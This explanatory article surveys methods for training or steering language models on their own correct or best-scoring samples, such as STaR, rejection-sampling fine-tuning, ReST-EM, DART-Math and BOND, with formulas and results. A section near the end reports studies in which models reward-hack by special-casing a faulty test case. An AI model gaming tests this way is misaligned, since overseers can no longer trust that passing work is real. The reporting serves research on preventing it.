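# Training and steering a language model on its own successful outputs

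## What it means to use a model's own successes as the target

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions are probabilities, and it picks among them at random, so asking the same question ten times will usually produce ten different answers, some right and some wrong. A family of methods uses this variation to improve the model without anyone having to write worked solutions by hand. Developers sample many answers from the model, pick out the good ones, and then either train the model to produce more like them or shift its internal computations in their direction. Reinforcement learning is the best-known of these methods, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that it has become the standard way to tune language models for reasoning tasks.

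Researchers disagree about what these methods achieve. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation, which makes a model give answers it could already produce more often, from creation, which enables it to produce new ones. If training only elicits, the trained model is limited to answers that the base model (the model before the training or steering) could already produce. The distinction also matters for questions whose answers nobody can check, where the aim is to get a model to state what it already encodes.

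### A distribution over answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token, appends it and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, write out in this form:

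p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model spreads probability over every possible answer to a question, and each run produces one answer drawn from that distribution, called a sample or rollout. An unlucky token early on can make the rest of the text go wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) includes a short logic puzzle about an engine, the rain and a valve, along with four responses from a small model. One response was right, one was wrong, and two contained no readable answer.

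Running more attempts does not always settle whether a model "can" solve a problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) took 148 starting points from which two small models had succeeded on some but not all of four attempts at a mathematics problem. Bulut then ran four more attempts from each. On the new attempts alone, 58 per cent of the starting points again led to both successes and failures.

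Sorting the samples requires a reward model or a verifier, which marks each sample right or wrong. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as the usual kinds of verifier. Kruszewski and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their program took the last block of Lean code in each sample and awarded 1 if the proof checker accepted it and 0 if not. Many verifiers are less strict. One that compares only the final answer will pass a lucky guess, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, recommends reading some of the successes to check whether the reasoning is sound. In the formulas below, "correct" means "accepted by the verifier".

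Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no such check. For these, developers collect pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The score only approximates human judgement, so it can be wrong where a person would judge correctly. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that reward models overfit their preference data and diverge from what users want.

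To measure how often a model succeeds, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. If each sample solves a problem with probability s, then k independent samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. At s = 0.2, this probability is 20 per cent for one sample and 89 per cent for ten. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k, because pass@1 doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. For example, a model that solves one problem on 40 per cent of attempts and another never also has a pass@1 of 20 per cent, but its pass@10 is only about 50 per cent.

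In practice s is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that substituting the measured success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. If one of five samples is correct, for example, this gives a pass@5 of 0.67, even though the five samples contain a success. The standard estimator uses n samples, of which c are correct, and is the fraction of all possible groups of k samples that include at least one correct sample: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

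### Conditioning on success

Suppose that a developer samples from the base model, throws away every wrong answer and keeps the rest. The answers that remain follow a new distribution, which the ordinary rule for conditional probability gives directly:

p(y | x, correct) = p(y | x) / p(correct | x) for every correct y, and 0 for every other y.

The denominator is the base model's success rate on that prompt, the sum of the probabilities of all its correct answers. Take a prompt with a success rate of 0.2, made up of two correct answers, A and B:

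| Answer | Base model | After filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.15 | 0.75 | × 5 |
| B (correct) | 0.05 | 0.25 | × 5 |
| All wrong answers | 0.80 | 0 | × 0 |

If a fifth of a model's answers are correct, keeping only those makes each correct answer five times as likely. A correct answer that was three times as likely as another correct answer still is. Filtering therefore doesn't make a neat proof more likely relative to a clumsy one if the verifier accepts both.

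The distance between the two distributions has an equally simple form. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ),

the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier q makes the answer than p did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions score zero. In the example the ratio is 5 for every answer that q can produce, so the average is ln 5, about 1.61 nats. The order of the two distributions matters. Measured the other way round the divergence would be infinite, because the base model gives 0.8 of its probability to answers that the filtered distribution rules out.

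In general, the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the base model p is ln(1/s), and no distribution that always answers correctly has a smaller one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *The Invisible Leash?*. For any q that produces only correct answers, KL(q ‖ p) equals ln(1/s) plus the divergence of q from the filtered distribution. That second term is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues take this as a reason to treat the filtered distribution as the proper goal of training, because it is always right and otherwise changes the base model as little as possible.

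The KL divergence needed to reach perfect success grows slowly as successes become rarer. It is 0.69 nats for a model that starts with a success rate of one half, 4.6 nats for one in a hundred, and 13.8 nats for one in a million. Raising the success rate only part of the way requires less divergence. Many training methods maximise the verifier's reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence, and the exact solution also multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, but a smaller one. Raising the success rate in the example from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 2.5 and requires a divergence of about 0.22 nats.

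Wu and colleagues also conclude that exact reweighting of this kind cannot lower the expected pass@k for any k. So if an experiment finds that a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get thousands of attempts, the loss comes from how training approximated the target, not from the target itself.

### When there is nothing to keep

Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so an answer that has zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the target. If the overall success rate is zero, the formula divides by zero and there is no target. Building on this point, Lv and colleagues define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot give a model capacities that its base model lacks.

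The algebra is sound, but the definition covers almost everything. A softmax gives every token some probability, as Wu and colleagues note, so every finite answer has some too. By that definition, even a very weak model "has" the proof of any theorem whose proof is short enough for it to write down. Coverage matters in practice, meaning whether the base model gives good answers enough probability for one to turn up in a feasible number of samples. Best-of-n sampling draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage, in a precise version of this sense, is necessary and sufficient for it to work.

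Sampling can never prove that coverage is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.00037, or about one in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer who drew a few times as many samples might therefore find a success to use as the target.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Some methods also need the failures, because they use the difference between right and wrong answers. For these methods, the choice of which answers to compare matters a great deal. If a model gets an easy question right nine times in ten and a hard one right once in ten, then ten samples of each will give about nine correct answers to the easy question and one to the hard question. The wrong answers will show the reverse, so most of the difference between the correct and wrong answers will come from the difference between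 the two questions.

Work on activations shows the problem most clearly. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, or hidden states. In the model studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each list has 2,560 numbers. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on such lists, could predict from the activations at the end of a programming prompt whether the program that followed would be correct. But prompt length also predicted correctness better than chance, so the researchers had to remove the linear effect of length from the activations before concluding that they held any other information about correctness.

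Bulut shows how badly this can mislead. He rebuilt a published probe that appeared to predict, from the first few tokens of a solution, whether the solution would succeed. He measured it by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rebuilt probe reached 0.849 across problems but only 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, because it had been detecting how difficult the problem was. Any score that depends only on the question must get exactly 0.5 on the within-problem test, since it gives every attempt at the problem the same value.

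When all the answers come from one prompt, topic and difficulty are constant, so the remaining differences more closely reflect what made the good answer good. Researchers apply the same principle when they steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for instance, the two texts in each pair share a question and differ only in the letter of the answer.

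Correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt can still differ in length, timing and other features that accompany correctness without causing it. Kirin's probe, reading only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74 per cent of 73 same-question pairs, so it picked up something besides difficulty. However, the signal was strongest in pairs where the incorrect answer would go on to state its conclusion earlier than the correct one.

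### Three senses of "the model already has it"

The claim that training only brings out what a model already has can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the simplest sense, the model produces the complete answer within a practical number of samples. Qu calls this full-solution support, and Li and Liu use the term accessible support. It always depends on how many samples are drawn. A training run that draws 64 samples per prompt will almost always find a solution that appears once in five attempts and almost never find one that appears once in 100,000, though both exist in the model's distribution.

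A model may also be able to carry out each step of a solution but fail to combine them. In Qu's test case, which uses five-digit strings, the models can move every digit one place to the left and can add three to the first digit, but they fail when a problem requires a sequence of both. Filtering then has no complete answers to keep, even though the models arguably have the skills they need.

Finally, a model may encode an answer in its activations without stating it, which researchers call latent knowledge. The usual evidence comes from probes. A probe shows that an outside observer can extract some information from the activations, but Kirin stresses that this does not show the model uses that information. The information may also be available in the visible text, since a second language model that read only that text predicted correctness about as well as Kirin's probe did. If a model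 encodes a fact that it never states, sampling and filtering will miss it no matter how good the verifier is.

### The ideal target and the trained network

The conditioning formula deals with one prompt at a time and assumes each probability can change independently. But a network uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to prompts not used in training. Real training can therefore fall short of the ideal target or overshoot it.

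It falls short mainly in variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty in the objective, the training signal depends only on whether an answer is correct. In the example above, a model that always gives answer A receives the same reward as one that keeps the split of 0.75 to 0.25. Adding the penalty gives the model a reason to keep the split, but *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that trained models still lose variety. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this loss to the direction in which reinforcement learning measures the model's distance from the target. Measuring in that direction penalizes a model heavily for writing what the target excludes but hardly at all for leaving out what the target contains. On one theorem, their model trained with GRPO, a widely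 used reinforcement learning algorithm, wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

A model can go past the target only by generalising, and Qu's experiment gives a clear example. Qu first trained three small models until each could perform the two string operations almost perfectly in isolation. None of them solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined operations, even with 64 samples per problem. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at zero, as one would expect when there are no successes to reinforce, but Gemma-3-1B rose to a pass@1 of 0.476 on the held-out problems, averaged over three runs.

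According to the training logs, before reinforcement learning Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. Conditioning on success strictly prompt by prompt would have made the model reliable on those six and changed nothing elsewhere. Instead, the network learned something that transferred to problems it had never trained on and had never been seen to solve. These were tiny models on an artificial task, but the result is enough to show that the formula does not set a limit on what a trained network can learn from its own successes.

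## Fine-tuning on correct answers only: STaR and its successors

The most direct way to move a network towards the filtered distribution is to draw samples from that distribution and train on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a smaller set of examples, and here the examples are correct answers that the model itself wrote. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights so that every token becomes more probable given the tokens before it, exactly as it would with solutions written by people. The usual procedure has five steps:

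1. Sample one or more answers to each problem in a training set.
2. Compare each final answer with the known correct one, and discard the samples that do not match.
3. Remove near-duplicates from what remains.
4. Fine-tune a model on the rest.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

The training set needs a final answer for each problem but no worked solutions.

### STaR

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a model with six billion adjustable weights. They prompted GPT-J with a few worked examples so that it would write a rationale, a short piece of step-by-step reasoning, before its answer. They generated only one rationale per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, so there were no duplicates to remove. If the answer was right, they kept the rationale. In every round they trained afresh from the original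 GPT-J to limit overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

A problem that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called rationalization. For each failed problem, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify it. If the rationale ended in that answer, they added the problem and rationale to the training set without the hint.

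The hint is meant to make the model sample directly from the filtered distribution. If it worked perfectly, one attempt with the hint would replace an average of 1/s attempts without it, where s is the success rate without the hint. In practice, a model that can see the answer may write reasoning that doesn't lead to it and then state it anyway. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that rationalization produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning in preliminary experiments.

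Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy is in per cent:

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
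| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, reached 73.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning to answer directly. Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, where it added only 0.5 per cent of the training problems to the data.

The arithmetic experiment bears more directly on whether such training can create ability. Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, and longer ones almost never. One round with rationalization raised two-digit accuracy to 32 per cent, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5 per cent of sums of one to five digits right. Without rationalization, the model generally failed at sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. In a further run that added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which it had never seen. This is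 the kind of generalisation Qu observed, and it goes well beyond making known answers more likely. But GPT-J did not work out addition alone, because the prompts demonstrated the written procedure for one to five digits and the hints supplied the correct totals.

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving through this loop, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance.

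### Many samples per problem

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many answers to each problem instead of one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then drew 100 samples for each training question. They discarded samples with a wrong final answer, and used Python to find and discard those with faulty arithmetic. To remove duplicates, they kept one solution for each distinct ordered list of equations, so solutions with the same equations in a different order both stayed. They added the remaining samples to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set. They did not repeat the process.

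| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, human solutions only (%) | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 |
| Accuracy, with filtered samples added (%) | 41.7 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| Correct samples per question, out of 100 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct correct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model in the table produced the most correct samples and gained nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues argue that it had overfitted the training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. Two other results support this explanation. Training on all the correct samples, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones. Pooling samples from four models of 7 and 13 billion weights gave 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and training on them raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3 per cent. The 33B model also improved, to 57.9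 per cent, once its training set included the other models' solutions. Some of the gain from pooling therefore came from solutions that the model had not written.

### ReST-EM and expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, repeats the cycle and has a formal justification. Expectation-maximisation is an old statistical technique that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting a model to the estimate. With a verifier that awards 1 or 0, the derivation is short. The aim is to raise ln s, the logarithm of the success rate. For any distribution q that produces only correct answers, the identity in Wu and colleagues' proof rearranges to

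ln s ≥ −KL(q ‖ p_θ),

where p_θ is the network with weights θ. The two sides are equal only if q is the filtered distribution.

- **E-step:** hold the network fixed and choose the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. This is the filtered distribution, so sampling and discarding the wrong answers draws from it.
- **M-step:** hold q fixed and change the weights to make KL(q ‖ p_θ) as small as possible. This is the same as maximising Σ q(y) ln p_θ(y | x), the ordinary objective for fine-tuning on the correct samples.

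The E-step makes the bound tight and the M-step cannot lower it, so the average of ln s over the training problems cannot fall. This guarantee requires both steps to be exact and doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

The M-step also measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one Kruszewski and colleagues blame for lost variety in reinforcement learning. In this direction, the loss is large when the model gives a correct answer very little probability. This may help explain why the fine-tuned PaLM 2-L, the larger of Google's models in the study, beat its base model at every number of samples Singh and colleagues tried, though the gap was usually widest for a single sample.

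In each round, Singh and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 on APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most ten correct samples per problem and always fine-tuned the original base model. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that gains shrank as models got larger.

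If fine-tuning reproduced the filtered distribution exactly, a second round would change nothing, because every sample would already be correct. In practice, further rounds helped on MATH, where PaLM 2-L reached 41.9 per cent after three rounds, compared with 40.3 per cent after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

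They also compared training on model-written and human-written solutions to the same 5,000 or so questions, with one solution per question, and the model-written solutions improved the model more. They suggest this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would already write. If so, part of the benefit may have little to do with selecting correct answers. Apple's simple self-distillation tests this possibility by training on unselected samples.

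### Use in 2025 and 2026

Rejection sampling remains a common way to build fine-tuning data for mathematics, but often a stronger model writes the samples. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 answers each question several times and the student trains on the correct responses. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also defines rejection sampling as using a teacher. A student trained this way can learn solutions it would almost never have written itself, so its improvement is poor evidence about what it could already do. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own.

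Recent papers mainly use the original STaR loop as a baseline or build on it. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main baseline and warns that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends STaR from ordinary reasoning steps to strategies for reasoning, again by sampling attempts, verifying them and training on the successes.

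### The bias towards easy problems

Suppose a developer draws 64 samples for every problem. A problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time yields about 58 correct answers. One it solves 1 per cent of the time yields 0.64 on average, with only a 47 per cent chance of yielding any. If the developer trains on every correct answer, the easy problem, which the model can already solve, gets 90 times the weight of the hard one.

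Expectation-maximisation weights every problem equally, because the filtered distribution sums to one for each. The imbalance appears when developers pool the correct samples into one file. Keeping at most ten per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, would cut the ratio in the example to about 16 to one, but more than half the problems as hard as this one would still have no correct samples.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias towards easier problems in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset that includes filtered answers to the MATH training problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems, but the dataset had no new correct answer for 51.1 per cent of them, and answers to the rest made up only 10.5 per cent of the samples.

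DART-Math samples more attempts on hard problems and tests two rules for doing so. The Uniform rule keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers. Prop2Diff collects correct answers in proportion to how often the model fails a problem, up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. Both rules need a limit on attempts because some problems never reach their quota.

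All the samples came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model specialised in mathematics. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million of them, which took the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 processor, and built two datasets of roughly 590,000 examples. For comparison they made a third of the same size by ordinary rejection sampling from the same model. These are the results for Llama3-8B, with accuracy in per cent:

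| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 39.7 | 81.7 | 35.2 |
| Uniform | 45.3 | 82.5 | 38.7 |
| Prop2Diff | 46.6 | 81.1 | 39.7 |

Because the datasets had the same size and source, the difference comes from how the examples were divided among problems. Adding one correct answer for each neglected hard problem to the ordinary dataset had little effect on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples. For two stronger base models, Llama3-70B and DeepSeekMath-7B, the average gain was only about one point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what the training problems could teach.

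The remedy depends on coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least once in repeated attempts. It was practical on MATH because DeepSeekMath-7B-RL could solve about 90 per cent of a 500-problem test subset within a little over 100 attempts per problem.

### What the wrong answers contain

Rejection sampling throws away every failed attempt. To examine what this discards, Deng and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. The model was almost always right on about 40 per cent of the problems and almost always wrong on about 18 per cent. For the remaining problems, roughly 42 per cent, it produced both right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which can be compared.

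On some problems, the model often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests a consistent misunderstanding. On others, it failed rarely and in a different way each time. Rejection sampling treats these cases alike because it uses only the correct attempts.

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO use failed attempts by making them less likely. TrajFusion, a method from Deng and colleagues, instead includes them in the training text. It puts one or more wrong attempts before a correct one, with a stock phrase after each wrong attempt to mark that it failed and another follows. The model then trains on the whole sequence in the ordinary way, so it learns to write an attempt, reject it and try again.

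The number of wrong attempts in each example is proportional to the error rate multiplied by the number of different wrong answers, up to a fixed maximum. If 8 of 16 samples are wrong and give four different answers, the product is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If all eight give the same answer, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The program chooses the most frequent wrong answers first and uses the shortest attempt that produced each one. If all the samples are correct, the example contains only a correct solution, as in ordinary rejection sampling. Problems with no correct sample are dropped, so a model that never succeeds gets no training examples.

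When trained on 15,000 examples, LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0 per cent on six mathematics tests with TrajFusion and 27.9 per cent with ordinary rejection sampling, which used the same problems and correct solutions. With 100,000 examples, TrajFusion's advantage was about 3 points. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the advantage was 3.0 points with 15,000 examples and 2.1 points with 100,000.

Because the fused examples are longer, the model also trained on more text, so the comparison alone cannot show that the errors themselves were useful. In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues held the average number of wrong attempts constant and varied only which ones they used. The model scored 2.5 points higher on MATH when it trained on attempts with different wrong answers than when the attempts repeated the most common wrong answer, so the content of the errors mattered as well as the amount. The errors in all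 these experiments came from a teacher model, so it remains open whether a model would learn as much from its own errors.

### Correct answers reached by bad reasoning

When a verifier passes a lucky guess, fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the reasoning behind it. Zelikman and colleagues saw this on CommonsenseQA, where a guess among the five options is right 20 per cent of the time. A model that reasoned soundly on 20 per cent of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 36 per cent, close to GPT-J's accuracy before training, and 44 per cent of the rationales that survived filtering would justify lucky guesses.

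In the STaR experiment, some of GPT-J's correct answers came with empty arguments. One pattern was to say that the answer must have some property, assert that the chosen option has it, and conclude that the option is correct.

When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, the model more often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and models trained on those solutions did worse. On arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues sampled just as randomly and it still helped, but their Python check also removed solutions with faulty calculations.

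Accepted solutions to hard problems are the most likely to contain flawed reasoning. Suppose that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer on 1 per cent of attempts at any problem. If sound reasoning succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts, about one in 90 accepted solutions is flawed, but if it succeeds on 1 per cent, half are. DART-Math samples hard problems more heavily, which gives these flawed solutions more weight, and Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning behind correct answers.

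Training on a model's reasoning can also pass on a habit that the final answers do not show. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, posted in August 2025 by the LessWrong users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, showed this with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making a special exception for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack.

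The researchers sampled solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28 per cent of the time. They then selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, used a second language model to remove any remaining hacks, and removed by hand two or three that it had missed. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples.

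On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before, although every answer in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell. The reasoning that came before the answers is probably the explanation. In half of the samples the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it identified one as incorrect. In one sample, it noticed that a test for the smallest of three numbers was wrong, considered working around it, and then wrote the correct function.

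The same 146 examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, they reduced it, but less than training with the instruction left in did. The researchers did not train on the programs alone with the reasoning removed, which would have tested more directly whether the reasoning passed on the tendency to hack. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

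STaR's rationalization also samples with extra text in the prompt and deletes that text before training. What the deleted text encourages seems to matter a great deal. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement by sampling with prompts that were less permissive of cheating than the training prompts. In one experiment, they drew 50 responses per task from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned on the best according to an easily gamed score. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased cheating, even when that prompt discouraged it. Sampling with a neutral prompt and then training with one that encouraged cheating reduced it, but the model followed instructions slightly less well.

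## Copying the best of n samples: BOND

Rejection sampling needs a verifier, but for summaries or advice developers usually have only a reward model, which scores answers without classifying them as successes or failures. They can still use best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers to the same prompt.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged, so returning the best of 16 answers means generating and scoring all 16 for every question. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model to write in a single attempt what best-of-n sampling would return. The name stands for Best-of-N Distillation, and distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another model or procedure. The extra sampling then happens during training, and the model generates only one answer to each user's question.

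### The best-of-n distribution

To imitate best-of-n sampling, one needs to know how often it returns each answer. Suppose the reward model never gives two different answers the same score. For an answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a single sample from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores lower. The winner of n samples scores no higher than y only when all n of them do, which happens with probability F(y)^n. By the same reasoning, the winner scores lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the winner is y itself:

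p_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Take a model that gives a bad answer half the time, a fair one 30 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent of the time. With n = 4:

| Answer | Base model | F | F⁻ | Best of 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | × 0.125 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3471 | × 1.16 |
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5904 | × 2.95 |

Best-of-n sampling multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on the answer's rank and never exceeds n, whereas filtering with a verifier multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the base model gives an answer once in a million attempts, sampling with n = 16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, so poor coverage limits best-of-n sampling too.

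A verifier is a reward model with two possible scores. If the program breaks ties at random, the correct answers together have probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, the same formula as for pass@k, and they keep their relative proportions. As n grows, the best-of-n distribution approaches the filtered one.

### The distance from the base model

Researchers usually calculate how far best-of-n sampling moves from the base model with a short formula:

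KL(p_n ‖ p) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence can be derived from each answer's rank u, the share of base-model samples that score no higher. If every answer is very improbable, the ranks of the base model's samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n × u^(n−1). That density is also the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u. The divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm over the answers that best-of-n selects, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

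The formula is exact for a continuous distribution, in which no answer comes up twice. A language model samples from a discrete set of answers, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula then gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In the example, the formula gives 0.64 nats, but the true divergence is 0.56 because four draws from three possible answers always include a repeat.

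The gap can become very large. As n grows in the example, the winner is almost always the good answer, so the true divergence levels off at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while the formula keeps rising and reaches 3.62 at n = 100. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is useless for a model that almost always writes the same answer, because picking the best of 16 then changes almost nothing, but the formula still gives 1.84 nats.

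Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measure the benefit by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh sample from the base model. In the continuous case, best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n + 1), which is 89 per cent at n = 8 for a divergence of 1.20 nats, and 98 per cent at n = 64 for 3.17 nats. They calculate that, at every n, this is within one percentage point of the highest win rate any distribution could reach at the same divergence, which makes best-of-n a sensible target for training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also finds it close to optimal for win rate, but not for average reward, which also depends on the size of each win.

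### How BOND trains towards the target

The simplest approach is to save the best of each n samples and fine-tune the model on them, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model instead of a verifier. Gui and colleagues tried this with the best of eight answers and saw only marginal improvement. BOND also has the model write new answers during training, and estimates how probable each one would be under the best-of-n distribution.

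That estimate requires the answer's rank. The program draws several samples from the base model for the same prompt and calculates the share that score no higher than the answer. If 12 out of 16 do, the estimated rank is 0.75. Sessa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the rank, and this method worked about as well.

For improbable answers, the best-of-n probability is close to n × p(y) × F(y)^(n−1). Taking logarithms shows that the same distribution solves a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward ln F(y), the logarithm of the answer's rank, and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1). A larger n means a weaker penalty. Only the order of the scores matters, so exaggerating the differences between answers without changing their order does not change the result.

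The logarithm also makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 50th to the top adds only 0.69. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make BOND harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning. But neither helps if the reward model ranks a flawed answer highest.

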